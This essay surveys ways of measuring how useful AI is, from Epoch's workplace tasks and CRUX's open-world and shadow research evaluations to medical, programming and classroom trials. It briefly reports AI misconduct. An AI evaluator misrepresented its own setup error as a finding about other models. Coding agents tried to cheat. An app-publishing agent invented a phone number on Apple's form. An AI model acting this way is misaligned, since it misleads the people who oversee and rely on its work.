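Freelance projects and bug reports come with a description that an outsider can follow, but employees often have to work out for themselves what a good result would look like. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The October round included six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Graders used a checklist of what Epoch would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

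Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. That analysis would have met many items on a checklist and still misled readers.

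*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found, in the November round, that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

That difference comes from one small organization's tasks and judgements, and another employer might see a smaller difference or the reverse. No model passed any task, but Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks are dropped from the test once AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always make AI look less useful than it is to the organization as a whole.

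### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues go further from the standard benchmark with what they call open-world evaluations. They give five loose criteria.

| Criterion | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox, closed off from the outside world | A real-world setting |
| Length | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work |
| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
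| Human intervention | Only for setting up | People may help when the agent gets stuck |
| Method of evaluation | An average score | Close study of the agent's logs |

An evaluation does not have to meet all five criteria. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Kapoor and colleagues include the project even though the agents worked in a sandbox, because it was a single long task, involved some human intervention, and came with a detailed qualitative analysis.

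Proponents of such evaluations argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate a model's usefulness. A benchmark needs tasks with precise instructions and answers that a program can check, and developers can train models on exactly that sort of task. Some platforms are used for both benchmarking and training. A model may therefore do very well on tasks that resemble its training but worse on a job with vague instructions, unexpected obstacles and other people involved. Its benchmark scores would then overstate its usefulness.

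Scores can also be too low, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs of crashed browsers and missing files showed. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, can also stop an agent, and nobody can sit through hundreds of benchmark tasks to solve them for it. Cost limits what benchmarks can test, too. Carlini's compiler cost about $20,000, and few researchers could afford to repeat a task like that hundreds of times. Benchmarks also report averages, but someone who wants an early warning needs to know what an agent can do with plenty of money and some help.

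Human guidance can make a large difference to what an agent achieves. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed on their own and tried to cheat. One of them, Claude Code, succeeded with human guidance. An agent's score on that task would therefore depend on how much guidance the testers allowed.

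Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open-world evaluations have serious drawbacks. They are poor for comparing models because, with one or two runs, luck may matter more than the difference between two agents. Other researchers cannot repeat them exactly, partly because the internet keeps changing. When people intervene, their contribution is hard to separate from the agent's. The logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for anyone to read in full, and judging the result may take an expert several days.

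Readers can also disagree about what an experiment was meant to show. Carlini's compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but users complained that it failed on a simple "hello world" program without extra setup. The project is impressive evidence that agents can work productively for a long time, but much weaker evidence that they can deliver software people would want to use.

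### An agent publishes an app

Kapoor and colleagues belong to CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a group of 17 researchers who plan to run such evaluations regularly. For the first one, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on the App Store. They were more interested in the publishing steps than in the programming. These steps include signing the app, putting a privacy policy online, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review.

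The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. The team gave it a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setting these up took about eight hours of human work and $50. The team did two practice runs without contacting Apple. They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that it could ask for help with things such as CAPTCHAs, but that unnecessary requests would count against it.

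In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app and submit it for review, at a cost of about $25. Apple then took ten days to approve it, and the agent checked for news every five minutes while it waited, which brought the total cost to about $1,000. Partway through, the agent changed its routine without being prompted and cut the cost of waiting from $35 an hour to $3.

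People stepped in five times. Four were due to Apple's rules or the test setup, such as a login that needed a human and a scaffold crash. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent could not find login details it already had and a team member suggested using them again. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for a real one, and the app passed review anyway. The team thinks telling the agent about the evaluation may have contributed to it inventing the number.

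The published app works, but its sound switch does nothing, and one screenshot in its store listing has obvious formatting errors. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment did not test how the agent would respond to them. A developer can't estimate from one success how often an agent would succeed, and the team did not study whether anyone wanted another breathing app. But the result did show that spammers might soon submit thousands of apps this way, and the team told Apple four weeks before publishing it. A benchmark of programming tasks would not have revealed this risk, because the uncertain steps all came after the programming.

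### Shadow evaluations of AI research

CRUX later tested whether agents can do original AI research, a much harder question. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted tasks with no known answer online and judges who understood them deeply. So they asked researchers with two unpublished papers for their research questions, gave each question to an agent, and had the researchers review what it wrote. They call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing its findings.

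The first question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and further credit for experiments. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

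The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but they were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first ideas were similar to their own. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and handled the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the scaffold. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

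Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring problems in the logs.

- The agents had poor judgement about what would count as good research. They tested promising ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave them up too quickly. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
- They did not respond creatively to criticism. A second AI agent reviewed their drafts and raised many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but they mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats.
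- They did not start again when an approach was failing. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.
- They managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of the money for model calls, even though their own reviewer was still rejecting the papers.
- They lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review.

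Several of these problems combined in the second agent's paper. After a few detection methods failed, the agent argued that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called this "a huge leap" from a handful of failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the setup may have encouraged this leap, because the agent had to produce a paper and could not report that it had no answer.

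### Bias and the role of the scaffold

The judges knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, also co-wrote one of the original studies. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which could have affected the study's design and their reading of the logs. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same disclosure in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* and invite people who disagree with them to join future studies.

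The team tried to limit these biases by including collaborators with different views and releasing the reviews and as much of the other material as they could. The collaborators still disagree about what went wrong. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they stuck to an early conclusion. The rejections seem more reliable as evidence than these explanations, since both papers broke the conference's rules and the reviewers' complaints were specific. But nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, so the study can't show how a person would have done.

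A reader of the essay objected that the study tested the scaffold along with the model. How well an agent plans its time, remembers instructions and decides when work is finished depends partly on the scaffold. Two-thirds of the surveyed collaborators also thought the scaffold might explain a failure. This concern had some basis, because the bug in OpenClaw forced one agent's session to restart 14 times and the other's five times, with some loss of context each time, but the two papers still had similar faults.

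To check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent did better in finding a real dataset, but it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. This makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the earlier problems. However, a single run that changes both the model and the scaffold can't show how much each contributed, and an agent might still do much better in a scaffold with better planning tools.

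A result from October 2026 appears to conflict with this. In "TasteVal", Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks and compared it with 24 human experts. They found that, compared with the best expert attempt at each task, Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, and that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

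In TasteVal, the model chooses experiments and draws conclusions, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments. In a shadow evaluation, the agent also has to decide what would answer the question, judge when the answer is good enough, and write a paper that convinces an expert. Inefficient use of computing power was not the shadow agents' main weakness, since the first two had plenty of money left when they stopped. TasteVal includes a comparison with humans, which the shadow evaluations lack.

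Opus 5.5 is also newer than the Opus 4.8 that wrote the rejected papers, so some of the contrast may be due to progress between models. A research team could reasonably take TasteVal as a reason to let a current model propose the team's next experiments. The team would want to see a current model do well in a shadow evaluation before letting one run a whole project unsupervised.

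## Measuring how people use AI and what it changes

Researchers choose the tasks in a benchmark or a shadow evaluation, and their choices may not match what people want from AI. The companies that run chatbots have usage data, which is a record of what their users ask for.

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day and used software to label what each one produced. Earlier editions had sampled single weeks. The most common outputs in its chat and Cowork apps were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

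Researchers can produce such figures without reading the conversations themselves. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymized transcripts, such as whether the user wanted help with work, how much Claude decided for itself and whether it succeeded. In Microsoft's *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a model wrote a short profile of each user from all their conversations, then used it to classify each conversation. This presumably helps with ambiguous requests, since a chemistry question could be for homework or for a job. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI ran automatic classifiers, without human review, on chats from heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and linked the results to those users' answers in a pop-up survey.

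The labels are weak evidence of whether the help was good. A model judges whether a conversation succeeded from the transcript alone, and if a chatbot names the right illness but the user settles on the wrong one, the transcript may still look like a success. Usage data also don't show what would have happened without AI. For example, Epoch AI had language models estimate how long engineers would have needed to write code that people had produced with AI. It warned that this estimate is an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or something different.

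Surveys of users provide only limited evidence of how AI affects them. Anthropic linked usage data from about 9,700 people to a survey in which 86% said AI made them faster and 68% said they learned more with it. But the respondents were Claude users who chose to respond, only 12% were women, and Anthropic acknowledges that skills can erode while people report learning more.

### Who controls the records

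These reports partly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's 2023 call for transparency reports, because the public can now see roughly what people use Claude for. But the June report doesn't estimate how often Claude gave users wrong medical or legal advice, and counting such harms was the core of the proposal. The company also chooses the categories, runs the classifiers and keeps the transcripts, so outsiders can reanalyse the totals it releases but can't check the labels against the conversations.

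Users can supply the records themselves. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), researchers recruited people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks, and asked for their complete ChatGPT histories. A program in each participant's browser removed names and contact details before the upload, but a history of several years may still mention enough life events to identify someone. The researchers therefore won't publish the conversations, though academics can apply to use a subset. With this method, researchers don't need the company to provide the data, but people who do paid online tasks may not be typical users. The privacy problem would also affect the public collections that the 2023 talk proposed.

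### Medical decisions with and without a chatbot

In a field trial, researchers randomly choose who gets an AI tool. With enough participants, the groups with and without the tool will be similar on average in everything else, including skill and enthusiasm, so a later difference too large to be due to chance is an effect of the tool. Comparing heavy and light users of a chatbot is less reliable, because the two groups may differ in many other ways.

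In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups in an online experiment without real patients. Participants read descriptions of everyday medical situations and said what condition might be involved and what care was needed, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three of the groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, with one model per group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

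Given the full description, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to a little under half of its answers.

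In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with users, partly because users left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely, the user's first message gave only some of the necessary facts. The models suggested 2.21 possible conditions on average, of which about a third were right, and the ones users chose were right only slightly more often. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

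Neither of two tests without human participants would have predicted this. On questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, models sometimes scored above 80% on topics where people using them scored below 20%. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, but it did well in different situations from real people.

The participants were not ill, and a worried patient might describe symptoms more carefully. The models date from 2024, and a newer one that asked better questions could recover some of the lost information. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models would narrow or widen the gap. The study is therefore weak evidence about today's chatbots, but strong evidence that a company can't show that a medical chatbot is useful by testing the model alone.

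### Programmers who won't work without AI

In METR's first trial of AI in programming, run from February to June 2025, experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, rather than for each developer. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, as Quartz (2026) reported.

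METR's finding that experts gained nothing does not apply to all programmers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three company trials with 4,867 developers and found that those with an early code-completion assistant finished 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more, which is consistent with METR's finding.

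METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. AI now cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low a measure of the speedup, because AI had become so popular that random assignment no longer worked properly.

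Some developers refused to take part in the trial because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also made recruitment harder. Time became difficult to measure too, because developers worked on other things while an AI agent was running.

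METR is considering several new study designs. It could run shorter experiments with higher pay, or give all developers the same tasks, though researchers would then be choosing the work again. It could also randomize by developer instead of by task. This would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise.

Surveys are easier to run than trials, but their results are less credible. Respondents to a May 2026 survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

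### From writing code to software that people use

Even a reliable measure of time saved would not show whether the world got more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub from first code to finished product. AI tools were not randomly assigned, so the study compared each developer who adopted one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when unrecorded AI use was less common.

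Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone) made 180% more commits, which are saved batches of changes. They also worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. Comparing 180% with 30% is slightly unfair, because agents that work alone cannot publish releases. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) explains that the researchers therefore calculated no effect on releases for those agents. Without them, the rise in commits is still 140%.

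The researchers' explanation is that people still have to review, test and publish the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight at some stage of the work, their type of model gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

With code and effort both at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it only to 1.26.

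The gains shrink again when the software reaches the public. The number of new apps has risen since 2025 in three of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues studied and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. Quartz notes that code written today may also ship months later. The researchers also could not observe software that companies write for themselves, where a tool with only twenty users may be very useful.

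### Why trials in schools disagree

Some of the largest recent trials have been in education, and the gains they report differ widely. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) tested a tutoring mode of its Gemini chatbot in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the teaching site Khan Academy, in Tennessee. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed their own AI tools. All three report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

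| Trial | Students with AI | Students without AI | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Sierra Leone | Gemini in half of mathematics lessons for eight weeks | Ordinary lessons | Mathematics test by an outside firm | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Khan Academy with Khanmigo in remedial sessions for two years | Usual remedial teaching, often with other software | District mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
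| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | Tools designed by the instructor | Classes that got the tools a term later | Exams without AI | +0.26 to +0.32 |

Students used AI very differently in Sierra Leone and Tennessee. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned the lessons and pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, for about 15 hours on average. In Tennessee, 96% of students tried Khanmigo, but the typical student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI, so most of them may have come from the practice itself.

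The students differed too. The Tennessee sessions were for students who had fallen behind. In Sierra Leone, students who were already good at mathematics gained more, and Google's estimates imply that a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06, which is close to the Tennessee result. The two trials' results for similar students may therefore differ less than their averages do.

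Persuading students to use an AI tutor more may not be enough to improve their learning. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of an AI reading programme. Nearly half of the children working without a human helper never opened the programme. Helpers raised weekly use by one to four minutes, but reading did not improve. By contrast, *StudentBench* (2026) found that students in arranged tutoring sessions for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones. AI tutors can evidently teach students who use them for a full lesson, but the Tennessee students in the reading trials mostly didn't use theirs that way.

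Low use could explain a small gain but not a loss, and in some earlier trials students did worse with AI, probably because it did the thinking they needed to practise. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial where school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in a later exam without it, while a version that only gave guidance avoided the harm. Most instructors in the 19-university trial made students attempt a problem before the AI gave an answer. Khanmigo also withholds answers, but its effect was small. Results also depend on whether students can use AI during the test. Li and colleagues used only exams taken without AI, and they point out that some earlier studies tested students who still had access to it.

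Li and colleagues credit their positive result to leaving the design to instructors, who know their students. That is plausible, but instructors who rebuild a course with technical support may improve it in ways that have little to do with AI. The trial's confidence intervals also start just above zero. A university could not conclude from this trial that buying a chatbot would raise its exam results.

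### Scoring the change in people

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, want this kind of evidence to become the normal way of evaluating AI. They collected 28 cases in which systems did well by conventional measures but served people badly, and found three recurring faults. Evaluators used a convenient number in place of what mattered, took performance with AI as proof of lasting skill, or reported an average that hid harm to some groups. Their alternative is to score the change in what a person can do:

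U = C_after − C_before

C is a list of measures of a person's capability for a particular goal and setting, such as the quality of their decisions or how much they remember. The utility U is therefore also a list, which the researchers prefer not to reduce to one number. C_before can be the person's ability before they ever used the system, which suits questions about learning, or their ability without AI at the same moment, which suits questions about assistance.

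An evaluator would first list the people affected and their goals, choose measures for each goal, predict how the system might help or harm, and then measure the results over time and by group. In an invented example, a coding assistant with an excellent benchmark score helps senior engineers (+0.4) but harms junior ones (−0.3) and security reviews (−0.5).

The definition does not work well for learning, because students improve over a term anyway. Subtracting their earlier ability would credit the AI with everything the teacher taught them. The final stage of Mondal and Bhardwaj's method does include comparisons with people working without AI, and the method depends on those comparisons more than is apparent from the formula.

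The obvious objection to all this is cost. Part of their answer is to simulate users with language models, which might show in days what would take a year to observe. They admit that simulated users may share the blind spots of the system under test, so they would first calibrate the simulations against data from real use. The medical experiment shows why this is necessary, since its simulated patients did not predict which conditions real people would recognize.

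### Slow organizations or slow trials

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the speed at which people and organizations change limits AI's impact more than AI's capability does. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. The GitHub results fit this view well, since human review held back a large volume of code. The Tennessee results fit too, since students mostly ignored the tutor even though it was free and available in every session.

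However, trials take so long that their results may understate what current AI can do for people. The medical study collected its data in late 2024 and appeared in February 2026. In less time than that, the best agents on the Remote Labor Index went from completing almost no projects acceptably to completing about two in five. Even the short trial in Sierra Leone began with one Gemini model and ended with a newer one.

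People sometimes adopt AI quickly. METR had trouble finding developers for its follow-up study partly because more of them no longer wanted to work without AI. But popularity doesn't prove that a tool helps, since the developers in METR's first trial believed AI was speeding them up while it slowed them down.

Repeating a trial with newer tools would help separate the two explanations. METR's follow-up is the closest to this so far, and its estimate for the ten returning developers moved from a loss towards a gain. The Tennessee trial ran until 2026 and was still held back by how seldom students asked for help, which supports the other explanation. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically during practice, a change that a more capable model alone would not have brought about.
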